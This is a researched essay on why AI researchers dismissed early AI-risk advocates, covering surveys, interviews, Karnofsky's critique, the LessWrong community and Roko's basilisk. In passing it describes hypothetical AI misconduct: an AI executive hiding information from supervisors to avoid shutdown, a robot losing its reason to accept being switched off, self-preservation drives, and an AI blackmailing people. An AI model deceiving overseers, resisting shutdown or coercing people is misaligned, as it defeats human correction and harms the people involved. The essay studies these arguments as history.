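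Legg and Goertzel were targets of the scorn and may exaggerate it, since successful people tend to enjoy remembering that others once laughed at them. But some of the scorn is in print. In 2012 the logician Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues argued that expecting AGI within a century was "fideistic", an act of faith that belonged in religion rather than science or engineering. The stigma seems real, but it wasn't specifically a reaction to talk of doom, because Legg and Goertzel faced it while wanting to build AGI. The advocates faced it too, because their warnings also depended on treating AGI as a realistic prospect.

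### Disowning outsiders

*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, even though philosophers have long struggled to find a feature that all science has and nothing else has. Gieryn called this practice boundary-work. Scientists credit science with qualities that something else lacks, and they choose those qualities to suit the opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, described science as empirical and useful when he was arguing against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when his rivals were engineers.

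Gieryn found that scientists can gain authority this way over a subject that others also claim. After the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in the 1870s, clergymen credited the nation's prayers, but Tyndall wanted people to listen to scientists instead. In 2009 futurists, novelists and the Singularity Institute were all telling the public what AI would do. When Horvitz compared their ideas to the Rapture, he was in effect telling people to ask AI researchers instead.

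Boundary-work can also keep rivals from using the field's name. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the theory that people's characters can be read from the bumps on their skulls. The city's anatomists complained that he had a quasi-religious mission, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to popular opinion rather than to experts. Combe compared himself to Galileo. The university denied him a chair, and he could not form a phrenological section in Britain's main scientific association.

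Critics of the Singularity Institute made very similar complaints, saying that it promised salvation or doom, ran no experiments and published mostly online. AI researchers also had a practical reason to keep their distance. If Singularity enthusiasts' predictions failed, officials who couldn't tell them from machine-learning professors might blame the professors, and researchers knew from the AI winters that this could cost them funding.

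The third gain is freedom from outside control. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication to keep technology from the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was a very small part of the problem, and pointed to espionage and equipment sales. AI researchers had a similar freedom to protect, because a public that fears extinction may demand regulation. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI with the biology that had led to a research moratorium, so they were almost certainly aware of this possibility.

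Gieryn did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Tyndall could call science both practical and pure because it is both. Similarly, an AI researcher could sincerely think the advocates were amateurs and also benefit from saying so.

Boundary-work fits this history well, but that is weak evidence, because scientists try to exclude people with good ideas as well as cranks. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from everything else. Stronger evidence would be a field treating the same claim differently depending on who made it. Wiener's warning received a reasoned reply in *Science*, while most researchers ignored the Singularity Institute's. But the two warnings came decades apart and weren't identical, so the comparison is only suggestive.

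### Money, careers and discomfort

AI researchers also had personal reasons to resist the warnings. Their grants, salaries and reputations depended on AI, and it is unpleasant to hear that your life's work might kill people. Russell suspected that some of his colleagues were defending AI out of loyalty to their field.

Self-interest doesn't explain much by itself, though, because it can lead people to announce the danger as well as dismiss it. Talk of superhuman machines can attract money, as it did before the AI winters. A professor applying for a grant in 2005 had good reason to avoid the subject, but by 2023 founders had good reason to bring it up when raising money. Some of the people with the most at stake, such as Amodei, have warned of the danger themselves.

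If money were the main cause, people in industry should be more dismissive than academics. A survey of 111 AI experts in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, allows a rough check. On a 5-point scale, average agreement that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.57 in industry and 3.27 among academics. But people in industry agreed less than academics that AGI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18) and that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Judging from the averages, the industry group had only 14 people, so chance could easily produce such differences. Academics also have grants and careers to protect, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

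In the survey, people's beliefs about AI also tended to match what they wanted from it. Those who wanted AGI soon leaned toward agreeing that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it built disagreed (1.8). Wishful thinking could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary reasoning, since someone who believes the off switch will always work has less reason to delay AGI.

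### Did the dismissers know the arguments?

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included PhD students, personal contacts and fellows of an AI-safety program in Cambridge. Participants rated how well they knew four machine-learning terms and four AI-safety terms, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

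| AI-safety term | Meaning | Know it well or fairly well | Have never or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency to seek things like self-preservation whatever the main goal | 21% | 63% |
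| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Most of these experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", one of the advocates' central ideas. Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but that figure covers only those who knew it at least fairly well. Recognizing terms is a harsh test of what people know, however. Few people outside Yudkowsky's circle had any reason to learn "coherent extrapolated volition", a term he coined. More than 40% of the experts also barely knew "empirical risk minimization", a basic idea in machine-learning theory. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many accepted the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the advocates' name for it.

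The experts who knew the least about instrumental convergence were somewhat more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The few safety researchers in the sample knew such terms better and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of this correlation. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the reading causing the worry.

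Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the paper's reading experiment offers little support for this. Field randomly assigned each participant to read either a warning by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the readings had any effect. The experiment was small, with about 22 people per passage continuing past the reading. Field's other explanation for the skepticism is that experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent, and that a few pages won't change such a basic outlook.

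Vael Gates tried explaining the arguments in person. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from submissions to two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Interviews*, the project's website, includes transcripts from the 83 who agreed to share them. In one example, Gates described an AI chief executive whose plans fail because people keep shutting it down, so it leaves information out of the memos its human supervisors must approve.

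About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this was dangerous. The same number accepted that such systems would have a dangerous incentive to avoid shutdown. Many were unsure, and 58 rejected the first argument at some point, including some who accepted it at another. Academics were only slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both arguments, and the difference could be due to chance.

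Researchers objected that normal development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, that nobody would write such a dangerous objective, or that people or other AIs would keep watch. LeCun had made much the same points in 2019. Many of the people Gates interviewed had never heard of alignment, and some came up with these objections on the spot. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because many researchers still had reasons to reject the arguments after hearing them from a patient interviewer.

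Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 had done something new at work because of it. This looks more promising than Field's result, but Gates had no comparison group and didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved.

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested, though nearly all said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific problem or an incentive. Others said it wasn't their problem, or wanted to see examples in existing systems first. Many interviewees assumed that companies, governments or somebody else was already dealing with it. Some of what the advocates took for dismissal was probably just specialists focusing on their own work.

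Both studies came too late to show what researchers knew in 2005, when the arguments were mostly on blogs and mailing lists. The advocates were partly responsible for that. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2023 and early 2024, 17 AI-safety experts discussed their own movement's mistakes. Common answers were that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments, been too insular and put people off with weird or extreme views. Many criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to reply.

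### The advocates had motives too

A bad motive for rejecting a claim doesn't make the claim true. Edinburgh's anatomists had positions to protect when they rejected phrenology, but they were right that the bumps on a skull don't reveal character. An AI researcher might likewise dismiss the advocates to protect a grant and still be right.

Self-interest could also explain the advocates' beliefs, though that wouldn't make them wrong either. The Singularity Institute needed donations, and preventing extinction is an unusually strong appeal for money. It is flattering to be one of the few who have noticed that the world is in danger. AI safety has also become a career, and Field's survey, which recommends that researchers learn more about AI safety, came out of a fellowship in the subject.

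Motives, like credentials, still matter to readers who can't judge the arguments. These readers can learn most from people who speak against their own interests, such as an advocate who admits that the danger is smaller than donors think, or a researcher who helped create modern AI and warns that it could be disastrous.

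## How did working outside academia affect the advocates' standing?

The Singularity Institute gave outsiders little to judge it by. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no university degree, and the institute published most of its ideas as blog posts. AI researchers normally judge competence by working programs or papers at the main conferences, and the institute had almost none of either. Even people with no motive to dismiss the work had reason to doubt it, and the most detailed early criticism came from someone sympathetic to it.

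### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, first heard the advocates' argument in 2007. He liked their blogs and accepted that powerful AI could be dangerous. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute to work out what to tell its donors. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Two of its researchers, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to get its ideas into academic publications, partly for the prestige.

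Karnofsky told the staff that he saw few "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. Patents, a successful product or publications would have counted, and he wasn't asking for degrees. He doubted, though, that the institute's philosophy papers were relevant. He reasoned that people with rare insight into AI should be able to turn some of it into something like better translation software. The staff replied that spreading knowledge of how to build general AI could be dangerous. They may well have been sincere, but this gave them a reason not to show working AI, which would have been the best evidence of their skill.

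Karnofsky's long critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, appeared on LessWrong in May 2012. He began by supposing that the institute designs an AI with what it believes are good goals, proves the design safe, and has 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% once somebody switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

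Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, but the driver can ignore it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the route. Nearly all software can run as a tool, so he expected that very advanced AI could too, and that it would be much safer that way. Finally, he objected that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, including a sudden jump to general AI. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

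The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about the institute's people. He had read most of the institute's enormous output without finding a clear answer to any of these objections. He took this as evidence of incompetence, since raising awareness of the risk was one of the institute's main goals. He also thought that claims this important, if well argued, should have won better endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement by either man supporting the institute's specific views, and he gathered from their talks that both disagreed.

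Karnofsky was also bothered by the staff's apparent belief that they were more rational than other people. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's Sequences and disagreed with very little in them. But he wrote that a series of enjoyable essays on what makes a good basketball player wouldn't show that the author could play. He worried that people who think they are unusually rational will blame disagreement on other people's irrationality when they should be improving their arguments. The institute's management had also clearly failed in 2009, when someone stole $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget.

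Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his response at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. In a longer public reply, he conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. He also reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees for the stolen money and now had several people checking its accounts.

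Muehlhauser disputed the rest. He argued that rationality only weakly predicts success, so a lack of prizes and wealth is weak evidence that someone thinks poorly. He also pointed out that agents are more powerful than tools, so people have good reasons to build them. Even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. He was right about the incentives, since AI companies now compete to sell agents.

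### What the missing endorsements meant

Four years later, Karnofsky had gone from critic to supporter of the cause. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that the most important question for him had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He had guessed that the experts had strong reasons for not being concerned but weren't bothering to argue with the institute, and that one of those reasons was the difference between tools and agents.

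Karnofsky's longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how these guesses failed. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the danger. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, because its message was so close to the institute's. The reception was much warmer, and friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher object that future AI would be a tool, so the unstated counterargument he had credited to the experts was apparently his own.

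Karnofsky concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the question. This question mixes technical and social considerations, doesn't belong to any branch of computer science, and had no bearing on problems that anyone needed to solve soon. If he was right, the lack of endorsements was weak evidence against the argument, because most people who could have endorsed it had never examined it. The lack of endorsements was still reasonable evidence that the institute was bad at persuading people.

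Karnofsky's own evidence was informal. Much of it came from conversations with friends in the region where the advocates were concentrated, and one of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor influence, and said he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind. But Vael Gates's 2022 interviews, in which most of the AI researchers had never heard of AI alignment, fit his account well.

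Karnofsky had come to respect the cause, but not all of the institute's research. By 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute had become MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had its own technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student review them. The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall, although one paper impressed its reviewer. Open Philanthropy judged that a bright graduate student working without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

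MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not the research was going well. This has some support, since Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. But a group with weak results could make the same prediction, and an outsider would have no way to tell the difference.

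Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. It also held MIRI partly responsible for the stigma, because it thought MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive and had put some off safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy didn't publish evidence for this, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a group it was funding.

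### Forum posts and conference papers

Authors who submit a paper to a major machine-learning conference wait months while several anonymous reviewers examine it, usually without knowing who wrote it. The reviewers expect proofs or experiments, as well as a comparison with earlier work. Most submissions are rejected, but an accepted paper has a fixed text that other researchers can cite, and it helps its authors get jobs.

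On LessWrong, anyone with an account can post an essay and get comments the same day, and votes determine how many people see it. A post may contain a proof or an experiment, but many consist entirely of argument, and they often cite other posts. The writer gains a reputation on the forum, but it counts for little with a university hiring committee. Professional credentials likewise count for little on the forum. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. New members need "significant trust" from existing ones, which they can earn by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

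David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who has long worked on existential risk, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment research as "very fringe". In a LessWrong discussion, he said machine-learning researchers looked down on the forum because its members had for years endorsed arguments that depend on unstated assumptions, for example that AIs will be "rational agents", which pursue a consistent set of goals. Researchers who noticed this, he said, concluded that people on LessWrong were at the peak of "mount stupid", internet slang for the stage when somebody knows a little about a subject and feels most confident. Karnofsky, who was not an AI researcher, had noticed nearly the same problem when he asked why an AI must be an agent.

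Krueger thought that many of these arguments contain an important intuition and that formal definitions, proofs or careful experiments could rescue them. Other users doubted that the arguments needed rescuing. One pointed out that many clear and well-argued books contain no proofs or experiments. Another thought it was fine to sketch ideas together before making them precise, as long as everyone knows they are sketches. People do develop ideas this way, but these sketches were public, and a stranger reading one had no way of knowing that its author was less sure of it than it sounded.

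Krueger also asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, some said they were too busy, and others said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. People with that attitude will not persuade many strangers, and when they do approach one, it can look like recruitment. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion they would feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing how the advocates came across, and did not accuse them of controlling anybody.

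The advocates' private vocabulary further hurt their standing. Karnofsky had read most of the institute's output and still misunderstood what it meant by a "Friendly AI team", a confusion that Muehlhauser called common and understandable. Advocates have kept writing this way. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal that its founders hoped would connect LessWrong with other scientists. A reader objected that general academics might feel the announcement wasn't addressed to them, and listed phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The editors answered that this was "just how we tend to talk".

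### A quarrel over one paper

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's experience shows how an academic paper fared among the advocates. In 2016 he, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The paper describes a game in which a person and a robot both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, so the robot has to learn them from what the person does.

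One attraction of this setup is that an uncertain robot has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it thinks a plan is equally likely to gain or lose its owner 10 points. If it goes ahead, the expected gain is 0. If it first lets the owner stop a bad plan, the expected gain is 5, because half the time the owner gains 10 and the other half nothing happens. Yudkowsky and others objected that this reason disappears once the robot has learned all it can. A robot that is sure of its answer gains nothing by waiting, even if a flaw in its design has made the answer wrong.

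About ten years after the paper came out, Hadfield-Menell wrote on Twitter that LessWrong seemed designed to keep out people with a different intellectual background. He said an economist had posted a theoretical paper there arguing that alignment has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. According to Hadfield-Menell, everybody attacked the assumptions instead of engaging with the theory, and the economist never worked on alignment again. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted the story because he thinks the forum is unusually good at telling "if X, then Y" apart from "X is true". Hadfield-Menell couldn't identify the economist, so he offered his own case.

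Hadfield-Menell said he had meant CIRL as a precise language for describing alignment problems and comparing solutions, but people from LessWrong kept attacking it as a failed solution. Habryka replied that they had hardly ignored it. He counted more than 100 posts and 500 comments about CIRL, and said he had personally spent over 50 hours on it. He thought LessWrong users were mostly answering Russell, who had presented the idea to the public as something much closer to a solution. Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on LessWrong, but he said he had explained the point in person many times, and that people should judge a paper by its contents, whatever a co-author says elsewhere. Habryka thought it was normal to consider everything the authors had said.

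Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research center and also wrote for LessWrong, criticized both sides. He agreed that Hadfield-Menell had explained the distinction, including to him in about 2017, and regretted never writing it up. He guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter had not read the paper, and thought MIRI had treated it uncharitably. But he also recalled that academic reviewers had made the same mistake about related papers, looking for a new algorithm and complaining when they didn't find one. Peer review would not have prevented this misunderstanding.

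Habryka's count shows that the paper got plenty of attention, but not whether people read it carefully. Hadfield-Menell guessed that at least four out of five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong would have an experience like his, but nobody has measured this. He took Habryka's remark, "I am not here to make you feel welcome", as an admission and left the conversation.

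### The community as an object of study

Academics have also studied how the community produces its ideas. In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday. Like an ethnography of a laboratory, it describes the group's practices, focusing on four: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, writing research papers, and running prize competitions.

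Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping movements, including effective altruism and the study of existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. A summary of Ahmed's talk at CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, refers to a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Members have spread into companies, universities and policy organizations, so their views reach well beyond the forums.

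The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models in the hope of reducing the risks. Such a student would meet the same outlook at every stage. If many safety researchers have followed this path, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers quoted by Transformer raised a related worry, noting that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers about AI systems that scheme against their users. They feared a repeat of the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior.

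However, graduate schools also select people with similar interests and teach them what to count as evidence. The journal issue's editors had a viewpoint too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes them as arguing that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish.

The community barely replied when someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong. None of the three comments discussed the findings. One reader found the text hard to get through and couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. One post that few people read is weak evidence of what the community thought.

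### Would journals have done better?

The advocates had a reasonable case for staying outside academia. Their early work contained few experiments or theorems, and it fell between computer science, philosophy and economics, so it is hard to say which journal would have published it. Even in 2016, Open Philanthropy struggled to find people qualified to review MIRI's papers. MacKinlay and Riedel argue that there is still a gap in publishing venues in 2026, because machine-learning conferences favor work that improves scores on standard tests, and theoretical alignment research usually doesn't.

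Journals are also slow. The people who set up the Alignment Forum said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but an online forum seemed to offer faster and more thorough review. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Mainstream machine-learning researchers seem to share some of this impatience, since they now post most papers online before review. Reviews can also be poor. Overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews often enough that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned the practice.

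The case for peer review is that some readers can't check the work themselves. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, an essay on effective altruism's own forum, points out that officials have neither the time nor the training to evaluate every technical claim. Nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments rely on it where they can. Forum votes are less useful to such readers, who would first have to know how good the voters are. A second post from the journal project, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, concedes that forum feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to AI safety reinvent existing methods, which a knowledgeable reviewer would probably have caught.

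Formal publication doesn't guarantee much checking either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded the papers in this small pilot, which had no mainstream AI papers for comparison, so it can't show that alignment research is worse than the rest of the field.

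AI risk was never completely shut out of academia. Good and Chalmers had published on the intelligence explosion in academic venues, and by 2012, as Muehlhauser noted, the leading AI textbook gave several pages to AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. The advocates could also have posted their ideas immediately and submitted the best for peer review later, as most machine-learning researchers do. Many safety researchers did eventually publish conference papers. The new venue, by now called *The Alignment Journal*, began inviting its first papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October, 26 years after the Singularity Institute's founding.

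## Why did the online community remind outsiders of a cult?

Very few outsiders read the advocates' papers, but anyone could read LessWrong, and reporters could visit its members. Outsiders found a founder whose essays members were expected to know, a belief that the world might soon end, appeals for money and, later, a winter ritual with a choir. Most of these things had an ordinary purpose, but together they looked much stranger than any did alone.

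### Required reading

The Sequences gave members a common vocabulary, so they didn't have to start every discussion from nothing, but that vocabulary also shut newcomers out. In *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015), a reporter who spent time with the community recalls trying and failing to read LessWrong, "which was written as if for aliens". In 2012 the forum's About page told new visitors that some people considered the Sequences the most important work they had ever read, and that comments showing familiarity with them would generally earn upvotes. One user, presumably half joking, wanted a more exclusive forum whose members had all studied the essays and shared their conclusions "in a horrifying manner".

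Yudkowsky had written nearly all of this canon, unlike the required reading for a typical university course, and had also founded both the forum and an institute that asked the forum's readers for money. Several people interviewed for Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* said the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. According to the article, Yudkowsky has little interest in running one. He has kept out of community organizing, spends his time with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation.

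Many members found the community through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky serialized from 2010 to 2015. In this fan fiction, Harry is a scientist who runs experiments on magic. It ran to thousands of pages and drew more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on the largest fan-fiction site. According to Harper's, a quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers had found the site through it. Readers could easily learn the ideas of the Sequences from the story, and to outsiders it looked like a recruiting tract. While the Harper's reporter was interviewing Yudkowsky, a student asked him to sign a copy "I am who I am", which is close to what God tells Moses from the burning bush.

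The survey also shows that readers did not simply adopt Yudkowsky's priorities. When asked what was most likely to kill at least 90% of humanity before 2100, they put engineered pandemics first, environmental collapse second and unfriendly AI third.

### Saving the world, and paying for it

Members believed that a handful of people might decide humanity's fate. This follows from the advocates' premises, because if the first superintelligent machine determines the future and hardly anyone is working to make it safe, each of those few people matters enormously. It also sounds like what a prophet tells disciples. Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president until early 2012, told the Harper's reporter that his plans were harder than making a billion dollars, but perhaps not as hard as founding the Roman Empire or the Catholic Church.

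Some members could see how this looked to outsiders. In the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a mathematics student complained that many bright people in graduate school did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible and became less willing to think about existential risk at all. As an example, the student cited Yudkowsky's remark about who would take over "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit him. A commenter agreed that the effort depended far too much on one man, pointing out that Einstein may have been the best bet to find a unified theory of physics but never found one. In 2014 the student added that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, but still thought the concerns were legitimate.

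The institute asked for donations because it had no university or government to pay its staff. Another newcomer in the same discussion wrote that being told a problem is too complicated to help with directly, "but you can give us money", set off "further alarm bells". A different user observed that the institute moved money from ordinary members to the people at the top and spent little on outsiders, as many cults do. The same is true of almost any research charity whose main expense is salaries, so the institute could hardly avoid the resemblance without underpaying its researchers or hiding what it paid them.

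### Houses, partners and a winter ritual

In the San Francisco Bay Area, many rationalists live together in group houses, and some are polyamorous (they have more than one partner, with everyone's consent). Sharing a house saves rent in an expensive region and gives company to people who often grew up feeling odd. At the end of a 2013 workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, one participant wrote in a note on the wall that there were other people who thought alike, and "i am not alone".

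Outsiders associate communal living and unconventional sex with cults. In a hostile essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) makes the more serious point that the community's marriages, feuds and sex lives are bound up with the organizations now asking for the public's trust. When colleagues are also housemates and partners, it is harder to criticize them or to leave. But these were customs of the Bay Area. Only 54.7% of the people in the 2013 survey were American, so nearly half lived far from there or at least came from somewhere else.

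The community also has a conference center in Berkeley called Lighthaven, with bedrooms and common areas for parties and weekend events. The newspaper article *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) calls it "a modern day temple".

The Secular Solstice is the community's holiday, and it invites the most direct comparison with religion. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who was raised Catholic, tried it out on 19 friends in a New York apartment in 2011. He wanted a tradition for people who shared his new worldview, and its songs and speeches move from light into darkness and back. Arnold now helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, and has earnestly called himself a "village priest".

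On December 6, 2025, nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley theater for the Bay Area's Solstice, with a live band and a choir of 28. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* reports that the chandeliers dimmed a little further with each somber song or speech. At the darkest point Arnold, his voice breaking, said, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights slowly came back up, and the evening ended with a song about people leaving Earth thousands of years from now. Yudkowsky also told the audience that going insane because the world is ending is "a skill issue".

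Some people walked out of the Solstice halfway through, and one who stayed called it "Depression as a service". Arnold explained afterwards, in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), that he had wanted to let people grieve in advance so that a vague fear would have less power over them, and had not meant to convert anybody. He expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism. He warned organizers against using a ritual with "a somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape people's beliefs, said it would be a bad mistake to hold such a dark Solstice every year, and promised a refund to anyone who left feeling worse.

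Duncan describes the same evening as a ceremony with "liturgical readings" for scattered "believers". The description is unkind but plausible, since Arnold used religious language himself. But a ritual is poor evidence that leaders control members, and these leaders circulated a complaints form, which controlling leaders don't usually do.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that probably did more harm to the community's image than any of its customs. It builds on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk*, a wiki page with the community's own account of the affair, gives these payoffs:

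| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get $10, they get $10 | You get $0, they get $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, they get $0 | You get $1, they get $1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The two choices will then always match, so you will get either $10 or $1, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" in which agents cooperate for this reason if they know enough about each other, even if they live at different times. Roko's argument then went roughly like this:

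1. If Alice can predict exactly what Bob will do, Bob can influence her before he exists. Suppose he will do things she likes if she has left him money, and things she hates if she hasn't. Alice now has a reason to leave the money.
2. A superintelligent AI that shared humanity's values would want to exist as soon as possible, because people are dying whom it could save.
3. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risk but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing it.
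4. The threat works only on people who have thought about it, so they are the ones the AI would punish. Merely reading the argument is then dangerous, like meeting the gaze of the mythical basilisk.

Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI. Retellings often present his argument as a plea for donations, which is nearly the reverse. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) quotes an exchange in which another user objected that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, and Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

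Most readers rejected the argument immediately. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did. The AI would keep the benefit of their past donations either way, and torturing them would only use up resources. Yudkowsky's decision theory was designed to avoid some reasoning of this kind, which is why the problem came up on his forum. But the theory would support the threat only if the two sides knew each other in great detail, and he later wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even on purpose. The AI would also prefer that people believe the threat without it having to act. And anyone who firmly ignores such threats gives the AI no reason to make them.

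Yudkowsky's reaction was far more memorable than these objections. He called Roko an idiot, wrote whole sentences in capital letters, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject for about five years. He said at the time that the post could give people nightmares and could give a future superintelligence a motive for blackmail, although he doubted that anybody knew enough for that to happen.

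Yudkowsky later said that he had "very foolishly yelled", that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, and that he had feared some other version might work. Most of his original comment is consistent with this. But in 2010 he had also written that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things", so outsiders had some reason to think he took the danger seriously, though much less reason to think his readers did.

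The ban spread the story and kept members from correcting it. A few months later an anonymous editor added the affair to the LessWrong article on RationalWiki, a site that mocks pseudoscience and cranks, and wrote that "they really do believe that". RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Bensinger points out that Slate's writer described LessWrong users as "freaked out" without establishing how many, if any, believed the argument.

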